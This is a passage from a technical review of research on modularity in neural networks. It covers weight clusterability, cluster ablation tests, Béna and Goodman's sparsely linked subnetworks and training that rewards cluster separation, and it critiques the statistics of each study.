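With two clusters, the effect disappeared for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with or without dropout. A likely explanation is that the algorithm split the networks between layers, into front and back. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so half of the network's original weights run from the inputs to the first hidden layer. If all layers had equally strong weights on average, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of about 0.34, very close to the scores in the top row. Shuffling weights within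 a layer cannot change the score of such a cut, because the score depends only on each layer's total weight. The trained and shuffled networks would therefore have nearly equal scores. This explanation would also mean that the lowest share of weight leaving a cluster in the table, 16 to 17%, reflects the network's shape rather than anything it learned.

Filan and colleagues conjectured that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons. The Alignment Newsletter asked what would happen with hundreds or thousands of clusters, numbers not tested in these experiments.

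### Do clusters reflect the structure of the task?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network can work on different things in parallel. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In the "halves-diff" dataset, the digits are random and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to an 8 gives 5. A network could read the halves separately and combine the results at the end. In the control dataset, "halves-same", both digits belong to the same class, and that class is the answer.

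Networks trained on halves-diff were more clusterable than the controls when each network was compared with its own shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower. The team made a similar pair of datasets for convolutional networks by putting the two images in separate input channels, and the independent pairs led to somewhat more clustering on both measures. The Alignment Newsletter summarized the paired-image experiment as increasing modularity, but for the fully connected networks this is true only relative to the shuffled copies.

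Another experiment went against the hypothesis. The team mixed MNIST digits with images of vertical lines for the network to count. If separate regions of the network handled the two kinds of image, the mixture should have led to lower n-cuts than either kind alone. Pruned networks without dropout averaged 7.36 on lines and 8.88 on digits. On the mixture, they averaged 7.96 when lines and digits shared class labels and 8.26 when they did not, both between the averages for the separate datasets. Filan describes the dataset experiments as having "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory".

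Experiments with random labels had clearer results. The team first trained networks on 60,000 images of pure noise, each with a random label, and the networks never did better than chance. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about the same as those of untrained networks. After pruning, none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, even after 1,000 epochs of training. The team then trained networks for longer on only 3,000 images, few enough to memorize. All ten networks without dropout learned every label and had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, averaging 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. The ten networks with dropout, which made memorization harder, averaged only 21% accuracy on the training images, and six of them had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles.

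So the training algorithm does not produce clusters automatically. A network apparently has to learn something for them to form, though what it learns can be meaningless. Networks that memorized noise were about as clustered (8.75) as networks trained without dropout to recognize digits (8.88). Randomly labeled noise has no natural subtasks, such as recognizing a loop or a stroke, that a network could assign to different clusters. Researchers therefore cannot infer from clustered weights that a network has broken its task into meaningful parts.

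### Encouraging clusters during training

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clustered without changing their architecture. One method adds a penalty on the low eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. If the kth eigenvalue is close to zero, the graph is easy to divide into k groups. Since the eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, training can reduce them along with the error. The team normalized each ReLU neuron's weights for this penalty.

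Computing eigenvalues is expensive, so they tested the penalty on small networks, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels:

| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
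| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average share of weight leaving a cluster from 59% to 46% but reduced accuracy by almost four percentage points. In unpruned networks, it lowered the n-cut by about 1.1, but the shuffled copies had even lower n-cuts, so the arrangement that training produced was less clustered than a random one. The penalty must have changed the sizes of the weights in a way that lowered the n-cut of almost any arrangement.

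The other method acts only on the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, weakens the connections between neurons with different tags, and strengthens those between neurons with the same tag. In the fully connected networks, the team multiplied the weakened connections by 0.6 and the strengthened ones by 4.6, which keeps the average strength the same because about nine connections in ten join neurons with different tags. After normal training, the networks were more clustered by both standards, especially after pruning, and just as accurate on the test images. A milder version, with factors of 0.8 and 2.8, had much less effect in convolutional networks.

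The tags are random, so at the start of training they are unrelated to digits or clothes. Any match between these clusters and particular jobs would have to develop as the network learns. None of the experiments looked for such a match, either in these networks or in those trained in the ordinary way. Filan and colleagues concluded that clusterability is common in image classifiers and that this gives some hope that the networks are modular in a more useful sense. But they had measured only weights, and Filan writes that "we have yet to demonstrate any functional relevance of this graphical notion". Hod and colleagues ablated the clusters to look for that relevance.

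## Do weight clusters do recognizable jobs?

*Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021), later retitled *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, was the first large test of whether weight clusters correspond to something a network does. The earlier *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* included only exploratory checks of how much each cluster contributed to performance.

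### Cutting clusters into pieces

The team studied fully connected and small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and three pretrained ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18). They processed each network in four steps:

1. Build a graph of the neurons. One version uses absolute weights as edges. The other uses the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' activities across a set of images, which is high if one activity steadily rises or falls with the other.
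2. Divide the graph by spectral clustering into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. The team did this once for the network as a whole and once layer by layer.
3. Cut each cluster into pieces that lie within a single layer, because layers at different depths represent different things.
4. Compare each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

For example, a cluster with 12 neurons in the second layer and 30 in the third becomes two pieces. The random groups for the smaller piece each contain 12 neurons from the second layer.

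### Importance and coherence

A person would normally have to inspect a group of neurons to decide whether it performs a comprehensible subtask. To automate this test, Hod and colleagues used two proxies based on their ideal modular network, in which each necessary subtask belongs to one group and each group has one subtask.

Removing a group from such a network should reduce the network's performance. Setting all the weights into and out of a group to zero removes it, and the accuracy the network then loses measures the group's importance.

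The neurons in a group with only one subtask should also respond to related features. The team called this coherence and measured it in three ways:

- Class range is the largest loss of accuracy on any class after ablation, minus the smallest. If removing a piece costs 30 percentage points on sevens and 2 on zeros, with the other digits in between, the range is 28.
- The visualization score comes from an artificial image that an algorithm adjusts to drive the piece's neurons as strongly as possible. It is the sum of the absolute values of their activities before the ReLU. A high score suggests that one picture suits them all.
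- Output entropy measures how widely the network spreads its class probabilities when it receives that image. Low entropy means the network confidently picks one class, which suggests that the piece is related to that class.

The team summarized each measure with two numbers. The Fisher statistic depends on how each piece ranks among the 20 groups in its comparison:

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the percentile of piece i. A piece that beats all 19 random groups has a percentile of 0.025, and one that loses to all of them has 0.975. F would average 0.98 if the clustering were no better than chance, and would be 3.69 if every piece beat all its random groups.

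The effect measure compares sizes instead of ranks. It is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for a piece and μ is the average result for its random groups. The team averaged this measure over all the pieces. A value of 1 means no difference. A piece with three times the average accuracy loss of its random groups scores 1.5, and a piece with no accuracy loss scores 0.

### Important pieces, but rarely specialized by class

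These are the ablation results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.527 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 0.407 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 0.790 |
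| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | 0.957 |

VGG-16 has the highest Fisher statistic for importance, 2.54, which is about what it would be if every piece ranked second among its 20 groups. But its Fisher statistic for class range is only 0.49, as if every piece ranked about 13th. Removing a piece of VGG-16 tends to do more damage than removing random neurons, but it spreads the damage more evenly across the classes.

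The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 have a significant Fisher statistic for importance (1.50), although their average effect is well below 1 (0.682). This can happen, for example, in an invented network with ten pieces. Removing any one of four pieces lowers accuracy more than removing any of its random groups, and six times as much as removing the average random group. Removing any one of the other six doesn't lower accuracy at all, and each ranks below all its random groups. The Fisher statistic is then 0.4 × 3.69 + 0.6 × 0.025 = 1.49, and the average effect is 0.4 × 12/7 = 0.69. The clustering has found some very important pieces, but the typical piece is less important than a random group.

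Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive, which makes sense if the aim is to find a few groups worth studying. But because of the logarithm, a first place raises the Fisher statistic far more than a last place lowers it. A clustering method can therefore score well just by producing pieces of very uneven importance. For example, a layer might have ten vital neurons, each doing a different job, and ninety that do almost nothing. A method that puts the vital neurons together will produce one extremely important piece, even though its neurons have no job in common.

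With two kinds of graph and two scopes for clustering, there are four clustering methods, and the team applied each measure to five networks. The 20 combinations for each measure came out as follows:

| Measure | Fisher statistic significantly above chance | Average effect favours the pieces by more than two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Class range | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
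| Visualization score | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Output entropy | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Both significant results for class range come from weight clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks. The stronger one, a Fisher statistic of 2.12 with an average effect of 0.407, is odd because the clusters tended to rank near the top in class range, yet their ranges were much smaller than the average random group's. This could happen if a few random groups had very large ranges or if many comparisons were ties. This result is weak evidence that the typical cluster serves particular classes.

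Filan calls the lack of class-specific structure a "negative result" and sees some tension with the common view that neurons learn high-level features, some of which should matter more for some classes than for others. However, a subtask doesn't have to match the class labels. A group that detects fur would help with many animals, and one that detects edges with almost everything. Class range is also a crude measure for ImageNet because it depends on only two of the 1,000 classes, the most and the least damaged.

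The visualization scores are the best evidence that pieces respond to shared features. The advantage is usually modest. In VGG-16, the effect measures of 1.04 to 1.08 correspond to scores very roughly 10 to 15% higher than those of random groups. The score also depends on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron, as the n-cut does, so a cluster of neurons with large incoming weights could score well even if the neurons share no feature. Normalizing the neurons before both the clustering and the visualization would test for this.

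### Weights did about as well as activity

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between weight clusters and activity clusters. For clusters of the whole network, weights gave a higher Fisher statistic for importance than activity did in four of the five networks. This surprised them because a graph of weights contains no information about how the network behaves on real images. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about a network's organization without running it, but only as measured by these proxies.

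Activity clusters did much better than weight clusters on one test, the visualization scores of the CIFAR-10 networks, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 compared with 1.46 and 1.00. Redundancy might explain part of this difference. Neurons that are near-copies of one another have correlated activities, so they end up in the same cluster, and one image can excite them all. Redundancy can also make a cluster look important, because removing the cluster removes every copy, while removing a random group of neurons usually leaves some.

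The team gave two arguments that redundancy was not the whole explanation. First, activity clusters should pick up copies better than weight clusters do, but they were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, the team trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight decay, which should reduce redundancy, and reported that the clusters in these networks were often more important and coherent. The average effect for importance rose with all four clustering methods, from 0.682 to 1.033 for weight clusters of the whole network. But the Fisher statistic for those clusters fell from 1.50 to 1.27, and for layer-by-layer weight clusters it fell from 1.15 to 0.94, slightly below chance.

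The data for this second argument also have a problem. The ablation and visualization tables list the same 16 results for the networks without regularization, although they are supposed to describe different measurements. At least one set is presumably a copying error, which Filan's dissertation repeats. The redundancy check therefore needs redoing for at least one of the two kinds of test.

### A screen for groups worth studying

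Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups of neurons that deserve closer study. They acknowledge that it does not identify a group's subtask or show how groups are related, and that importance and coherence may not reliably indicate a comprehensible subtask.

The test also splits clusters by layer and removes one piece at a time, so it doesn't directly show whether whole communities are functional modules. In these fully connected networks, weights link only neurons in adjacent layers, so a single-layer piece of a cluster has no internal connections. Its neurons are grouped together because they have similar connections to other layers. Removing a whole community could have very different effects from removing one piece, because most of the average cluster's connection weight in Filan and colleagues' networks led outside the cluster. The test would be a fair substitute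 for removing the whole community if each community ran from input to output with no connections to the rest of the network, since removing its neurons from any one layer would then cut that path.

The experiments also include no double dissociation. Class range can show that removing a piece harms performance on sevens more than on zeros, and the random groups partly guard against the possibility that sevens are just easier to disrupt. But the team did not look for a second piece whose removal harms performance on zeros more than on sevens.

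The researchers came closest to finding recognizable jobs for clusters in networks they trained on paired-digit sums like those in the halves-diff dataset. They clustered the neurons in the first hidden layer, mapped how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with each pixel, and averaged the maps within each cluster. Almost all the clusters favoured one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups of neurons.

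Reading the left digit is a natural subtask here, so these clusters could plausibly be functional modules. But the weight graph includes the pixels as nodes, so the algorithm tends to group neurons that have strong connections to the same pixels. Preferring one side is therefore close to the criterion used to form the clusters, though the network still had to learn to separate the two sides. An ablation could further test whether the clusters are functional modules. Losing the ability to read either digit would make the sums wrong, so measuring overall accuracy would not be enough. An experimenter would have to check whether the network's wrong answers still depended on the other digit in the right way.

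### Similar causes and similar effects

Testing activity clusters by ablation assumes neurons that respond to similar things also have similar effects. Lange and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption. They found little agreement between upstream clusters, which group neurons by what drives them, and downstream clusters, which group neurons by what they affect.

The study uses four basic measures of the similarity between neurons i and j, whose activities are hᵢ and hⱼ. In the table, x is the input, y is the output, L is the error, and the averages run over all the test images:

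| Type | Two neurons are similar if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | their activities vary together across images | absolute covariance of hᵢ and hⱼ |
| Upstream | the same small changes to the input affect both | absolute average of (∂hᵢ/∂x) · (∂hⱼ/∂x) |
| Downstream | changing either affects the outputs in the same way | absolute average of (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) |
| Downstream | the effect of one on the error depends on the other | absolute average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

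Each measure also has a version that corrects for the neurons' individual scales, making eight in all. For each of the eight, the team looked for the grouping of a layer's neurons with the highest Q, using similarities instead of connection strengths. This procedure also determines the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 neurons.

If a layer had many almost equally good groupings, two measures could choose different ones by chance, and the disagreement between upstream and downstream clusters might not matter. Lange and colleagues checked this by taking the best grouping for one measure and calculating its Q under another, and the overall pattern held. The disagreement also persisted in networks with wider layers (256 neurons instead of 64) and with five hidden layers instead of two.

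Training made the upstream measures agree with one another. The downstream measures already agreed in untrained networks, so much of their agreement comes from the architecture and random starting weights.

The study also helps explain why dropout makes networks more clustered. In the original two-layer networks, dropout raised Q more than either of the weight penalties the team tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. The team had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. They concluded that it tends to make the neurons in each cluster near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can do another's job when training switches that one off. They suggest that this may also be why Filan and colleagues found more clustered weights in networks trained with dropout. If so, some of the best-separated clusters may consist of redundant neurons rather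 than distinct parts of a computation.

The distinction between causes and effects may help explain Hod and colleagues' results. Their activity clusters group neurons by correlation, an upstream measure. The visualization score is also an upstream test, while ablation is a downstream one. In the CIFAR-10 networks, activity clusters scored 2.34 and 2.67 on visualization but only 1.40 and 1.56 on importance, and they showed no significant class range. One might expect this if neurons that respond to the same things often have different effects, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two tests differ in other ways too.

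None of the eight measures directly tests whether a cluster is a functional module. Neurons can be similar without forming an independent part, and a functional module may need dissimilar neurons for different steps of its job. Lange and colleagues call Q only a proxy for modular design. They also note that recognizing handwritten digits may have no meaningful modular solution, and that upstream and downstream clusters may match better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

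Even so, they prefer to define modules by function. They argue that structural modularity is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions, and that distinct functions often need to share information. For example, a network can use an object's identity to help locate it in a cluttered scene, and its location to help identify it. A strict structural boundary between "what" and "where" could therefore make both jobs harder. They also cite Béna and Goodman's finding that even extremely sparse connections between two subnetworks do not always keep their functions separate.

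## Two linked subnetworks with a controlled number of connections

Béna and Goodman fixed the clusters in advance instead of letting training form them. Each of their networks has two subnetworks, with every possible connection inside them and only a chosen fraction of those between them. By varying that fraction, they could test directly whether structural modularity makes the parts of a network specialize.

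### A task that needs one bit of communication

Each subnetwork is recurrent, meaning its neurons feed back into one another and update their activity over multiple time steps (two to five in these experiments). In the main experiment, subnetworks A and B have 25 neurons each, and each receives an image of one handwritten digit. The whole network must output A's digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and B's digit otherwise.

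Suppose A sees a 0 and B sees a 3. One is even and the other is odd, so the answer is 3. If B saw an 8, the answer would be 0. Neither subnetwork can work out the answer from its own image, but they need to exchange very little. Each could recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit, "even" or "odd". (The paper's formula reverses the rule in its worked example. This makes no difference, because the networks learned to report both the selected digit and the rejected one.)

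Each subnetwork also has its own output layer, and whichever layer produces the highest value gives the network's answer. The output layers don't combine information from the two subnetworks, so information about B's digit can reach A only through the links.

### What Q implies about the number of links

A subnetwork of n neurons has n² internal connections, counting one from each neuron to itself. A fraction p of the n² possible links runs in each direction between the subnetworks. The whole network therefore has 2n² internal connections and 2pn² links, and the internal share is 1/(1 + p). Each subnetwork has half of the connection ends, so the internal share expected by chance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

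Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

With 25 neurons a side, there are 625 possible links in each direction:

| Fraction of links present (p) | Links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.490 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

At p = 0.1, Q is 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.5, which most researchers would consider very modular. About 62 connections run in each direction between the subnetworks, although the message they carry needs only one bit. Even the full identity of a digit needs only four bits, and each connection can carry a graded value at every time step. Reducing the 62 connections to one in each direction removes 98% of the connections between the subnetworks but raises Q by only 0.09.

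The formula does not include the size of the subnetworks, so with 1,000 neurons in each, a Q of 0.499 would still leave about 1,000 links between them in each direction.

### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, which correspond to three of the four properties they took from the Fodor tradition. The fourth, restricted access to outside information, is roughly what p controls.

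Probing tests whether a subnetwork carries only part of the overall function. After training, the experimenters freeze the network and train a separate classifier to identify a digit from one subnetwork's output. If the classifier can identify A's digit from subnetwork A but not B's digit, A is specialized. This measure is weak because the classifier can find information the network never uses. Béna and Goodman pointed out in their 2021 preprint that a classifier can identify digits well even from recurrent neurons with untrained weights.

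Ablation tests whether the parts can be modified separately. The experimenters again freeze the network, but they train one new readout on both subnetworks together to identify the digits. They then silence one subnetwork and see which digit the readout gets wrong. Redundancy can distort the result. If both subnetworks contain information about B's digit but B represents it more clearly, the readout may rely on B alone, which would make A look more specialized than it is.

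The correlation measure assesses domain specificity, or what a subnetwork responds to. It compares a subnetwork's activity on pairs of examples that share one of the digits. If activity is much more similar than usual when A's digit stays the same, and no more similar when B's digit does, the subnetwork is specialized in A's digit. But how strongly a subnetwork responds to a digit does not show how much that response affects the network's answer. Béna and Goodman cite the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, who compare this to a car's speedometer, which tracks the car's speed but is little help in understanding what moves it.

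All three measures lead to a score by the same steps. For subnetwork m and digit k, the experimenters rescale the raw result M so that 0 means no relationship (for probing, 10% accuracy, which is chance) and 1 means a perfect one. They then subtract one digit's result from the other's and compare the subnetworks:

M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b)/(1 − b)

Fᵐ = M̄(m, A's digit) − M̄(m, B's digit)

F = |Fᴬ − Fᴮ|/2

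The chance level is b. Suppose a probe on subnetwork A identifies A's digit 91% of the time and B's digit 37% of the time. The rescaled results are 0.9 and 0.3, so Fᴬ is 0.6. If B shows the reverse pattern, Fᴮ is −0.6 and the network's specialization F is 0.6. If both subnetworks favoured A's digit by 0.6, F would be 0. As in a double dissociation, F exceeds 0.5 only if the two subnetworks favour different digits, and it reaches 1 only if each is fully specialized in a different one.

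An intermediate score is harder to interpret. If A held both digits equally well and B held only its own digit, with a rescaled accuracy of 0.9, F would be 0.45, but two partly specialized subnetworks could get the same score.

### Specialization appears only near the maximum

Networks with Q above 0.4 showed only weak specialization. All three measures rose sharply as Q approached 0.5. The change looks more gradual when the measures are plotted against p on a logarithmic scale, because that scale spreads out the range from one to about 60 links, which Q compresses.

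The agreement matters because the measures have different weaknesses. Probing can make a subnetwork look less specialized than it is by counting information that the network does not use, while the ablation measure can make it look more specialized. Béna and Goodman take the similar trends as a sign that functional modularity may be a meaningful concept even though people dispute its definition.

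The 2021 preprint had already found much the same pattern in larger networks, with 100 neurons in each subnetwork. Two of its measures, one based on correlation and the other on retraining through a bottleneck, showed specialization only when Q was above 0.49. The third, which identifies the weights needed for each digit, began to rise at a Q of about 0.4. In networks of this size, Q = 0.49 corresponds to about 100 links in each direction, compared with about six when each subnetwork has 25 neurons.

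With the fewest links, the networks separated the two jobs best but could barely combine them. The 25-neuron networks answered only about 60% of examples correctly in this condition. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but chose between them at random would get 55% right. Accuracy rose with the number of links.

### Why spare links undo the division of labour

Sending one bit each way would be enough, but training doesn't penalize sending more. If subnetwork A receives enough information to identify B's digit, A can do both jobs without hurting the network's performance.

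The output rule probably encourages this. Suppose A has the highest output when the right answer is B's digit. Training then adjusts A to report B's digit, which A never sees. The error signal can reach B only through the links, so training also adjusts B to send A more useful information. A network with 62 links can carry much more of this information than one with only a few. Béna and Goodman report that networks with separate outputs often ended up with one main decision-making subnetwork, which had to be able to identify both digits.

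They add that a division between a decision-maker and an adviser might count as specialization, although their measures would miss it. This is the same task-list problem as in the two-block network, because the list here includes "recognize A's digit" and "recognize B's digit" but not "decide" or "advise".

### What else affects specialization

The number of links mattered most when each subnetwork received only its own digit. When Béna and Goodman gave both digits to both subnetworks, specialization fell greatly, because each one could learn both tasks without communication. Specialization then depended on the number of neurons, and it appeared when the subnetworks were too small for either one to recognize both digits.

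When both subnetworks fed a common output layer, they specialized more, and specialization no longer required such extremely sparse links between them. The very high sparsity threshold in the main experiment therefore depends partly on its winner-takes-all output. A bottleneck of five neurons before the output also increased specialization, possibly because it left less of the computation to the output layer.

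None of this helps much if the subtasks are hard to separate. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were equal and found that strongly correlated digits prevented specialization. If the digits always matched, recognizing one would be the same as recognizing the other. Béna and Goodman compare the correlation to photographs in which horses usually have a green background and cars a grey one. Replacing the digits with letters and drawing each side's letters from a different set made the subnetworks specialize more.

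*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) uses an idealized model that penalizes neural activity to analyse when the best representation gives two variables separate neurons. According to its theorem, separate neurons are optimal if every combination of the variables' extreme values can occur. Two variables that usually rise and fall together can still meet this condition, provided that each is sometimes at its highest when the other is at its lowest. The theorem doesn't directly predict Béna and Goodman's result, because digit classes have no natural highest or lowest value, but it shows that a single correlation coefficient may not determine whether two tasks are separable.

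Even with the wiring and the tasks fixed, the training schedule can change the outcome. *What Matters in Branch Specialization*, a 2021 workshop paper, trained networks with two identical branches that saw the same image of a striped patch. The branches had no links to each other and met only at the output layer. The networks had to report the angle and size of the pattern, and training alternated between the two tasks. The table gives the average error in angle after training, with different branches silenced:

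| Condition | Tasks alternate every epoch | Tasks alternate every ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0065 | 0.0835 |
| Less important branch silenced | 0.0065 | 0.1247 |
| More important branch silenced | 0.3392 | 0.2453 |
| Both branches silenced | 0.3392 | 0.3397 |

With rapid alternation, one branch estimated the angle alone and silencing the other made no difference, whereas with slower alternation both contributed. The networks in the second column also performed worse when intact, so poorer learning may explain some of the difference. Still, a graph of the permitted connections would be the same for both columns.

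### Specialization changes while a network runs

A recurrent network can be specialized at one moment and not at the next, so Béna and Goodman measured specialization at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a common output. They also varied when the subnetworks could communicate.

When the images stayed constant, densely linked subnetworks lost much of their specialization as soon as communication began, but no more after that. Béna and Goodman suggest that one exchange was enough because the whole image was available from the start. When they added new noise to the images at each step, later exchanges carried new information about the digits, and specialization in these subnetworks kept falling.

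In another version, each subnetwork first saw pure noise, and the digits appeared at random times. If A's digit appeared first, both A and B began to specialize in it, as B had no digit of its own yet. When B's digit appeared, B switched to specializing in that one. Both subnetworks then became less specialized as information continued to cross the links. The experiments compared networks with 1, 10 and 100 links, and these shifts were faster with more links.

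An ablation at a single time step could therefore be accurate for that step but misleading about B's overall role. B might appear to process A's digit, its own digit or both, depending on when the experimenter tests it. The connections are the same at every time step, so Q can't distinguish these cases.

Specialization can also develop over the course of training. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks with a penalty on the information shared by two groups of neurons. The tasks included remembering two independent bits and separating two mixed chaotic signals. Groupings in the neurons' activity appeared earlier in training than communities in the weights. The paper suggests that functional specialization probably drives the structural change. The order fits that idea, but the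 penalty acts directly on activity, so activity should change first anyway.

### Does the result carry over to large networks?

Béna and Goodman's networks are a counterexample to the claim that structural modularity guarantees specialization, even though their setting seems almost ideal for it, with two clear subtasks and separate inputs. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) also concluded, from a mathematical analysis of linear modules, that a modular architecture doesn't guarantee specialization, and they confirmed their theoretical results in nonlinear networks.

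The numerical threshold is much less likely to apply elsewhere, because it depends on the inputs, the outputs and the size of the message. A task that required constant exchange might need far more links, even with a sensible division of labour. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that a more complex setting might favour specialization, and that they could miss functional modules spread across both subnetworks because they measured only the two they built.

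At a fixed Q, the number of links between clusters grows with the square of the number of neurons, so large networks can have a great deal of spare bandwidth even when their clusters look well separated. The clusters in trained image classifiers are also less separated than Béna and Goodman's subnetworks. With p = 0.1, about 9% of the connections attached to each of those subnetworks lead to the other one, whereas about 67% of the connection weight in Filan and colleagues' ten-cluster networks leads to other clusters. The comparison is rough, since ten clusters naturally have more outside connections than two, but it gives little reason to expect specialization from the wiring alone.

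The scarcity that encouraged specialization depends on the task, however. A subnetwork of 25 neurons may have more capacity than it needs for two digits, while a far larger one may have too little for the thousands of features in photographs or text. A large network could therefore face stronger pressure to specialize than the small ones did.

Some larger image classifiers do specialize along structural lines. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) examines AlexNet, whose first two layers consist of two branches with no connections between them. AlexNet's designers originally split the network to train it on two processors. In the first layer, one branch developed black-and-white edge detectors and the other colour detectors. The same division appeared when researchers retrained the network and when they used other architectures or photographs. But in AlexNet's later branched layers,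 the pattern was so subtle that Voss and colleagues found it hard to distinguish from noise.

InceptionV1, another image classifier, has a clearer example deeper in the network. One branch holds 96 of a layer's 480 neurons and all 30 of the layer's curve-related features. If features were assigned to neurons at random, the probability of all 30 landing in that branch would be less than one in 10²⁰. The branch has larger filters than its neighbours, which may partly explain the grouping.

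Voss and colleagues found a similar division between colour and black-and-white in the weights of networks without branches, so the branches may have made an existing division more visible. This fits the finding that specialization requires separable inputs. But their evidence mostly concerns what neurons respond to, so it doesn't establish what each branch contributes to the final classification.

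Lesions gave more mixed results in another recurrent network. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025) trained a network to recognize human movements with a penalty on its wiring, and four communities formed. Removing any one of three communities badly damaged the recognition of walking. Removing either of two of those three did not harm the recognition of falling, and sometimes improved it. The communities differed in what they did, but recognizing walking needed several of them at once.

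Specialization can also arise without structural separation. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) compared a fully connected network with a set of isolated subnetworks, both trained on an objective that encouraged a division of labour. The objective alone produced functional modularity in the fully connected network, and isolating the parts strengthened it by removing the remaining interference. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made groups of neurons in standard architectures compete for inputs, which led different groups to respond to different classes with almost no loss of accuracy. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that sparsity penalties can also encourage task-specific parts when a network learns several tasks.

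## Training networks to keep their clusters separate

Ordinary training leaves clusters heavily interconnected, and a few dozen links between two small subnetworks can be enough to undo a division of labour. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks whose clusters hardly interact. In an early attempt, Filan and colleagues used an eigenvalue penalty, but they did not test what the resulting clusters did. Later studies tested the function of such clusters and found conflicting results.

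### A loss that rewards separation

Golechha and colleagues score one weight matrix at a time. They divide the neurons on each side of the matrix into k groups and pair each group on one side with a group on the other. Each pair is a cluster. The score C is the share of the squared weights that lies inside clusters:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² inside clusters)/(sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

If the clusters are equal in size and the weights are random, C is about 1/k. Training then minimizes the usual error minus a reward for separation:

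L = L_task − λC

The constant λ, which is 20 for the image classifiers, sets the size of the reward. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) describe an earlier form of the procedure in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*. They trained an image classifier for one epoch so that important connections could form, used spectral clustering to find four clusters in one layer, and then trained for ten more epochs with the extra term. After this training, about 99% of the layer's weight was inside clusters.

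Ordinary training comes nowhere near this. With two clusters, it gives a C of about 0.6, when chance is 0.5. The scores for Pythia-70m, a small language model, show how quickly the extra term changes the weights:

| Clusters (k) | Chance (1/k) | C before fine-tuning | C after two epochs with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

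Even the score of 0.601 may be no better than chance, because 1/k is the right baseline only when the clusters are equal in size. If the algorithm put 72% of the neurons on each side into one cluster and 28% into the other, random weights would score 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60. A comparison with shuffled weights would show whether 0.601 is above chance.

Clusters can also interact when C is high, because squaring the weights gives strong links more influence on the score. In each layer of the six-neuron network from the first section, 80% of the absolute weight lies inside the columns, but C is 32/34, or 0.94. Pythia's score of 0.966 for four clusters is compatible with a quarter of the absolute weight running between clusters, if all links within clusters share one strength and all links between clusters share another. The extra term does little to remove such weak links, because its gradient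 for a link between clusters is proportional to the link's strength and so shrinks as the link weakens.

### Separate clusters, but no extra specialization

Golechha and colleagues then ran the two ablation tests described in the first section. The ON test leaves only one cluster on, and the OFF test turns off only that cluster.

The first version of their paper, which appeared in February 2025 as *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, gave an encouraging account of a CIFAR-10 classifier. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for deer, and another for trucks. A third, which mainly recognized ships, also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The paper concluded that the clusters specialized in certain classes. (The intact network was more than 95% accurate on every class. That would be surprising on new photographs for a network with one convolutional layer, so these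 were presumably training images.)

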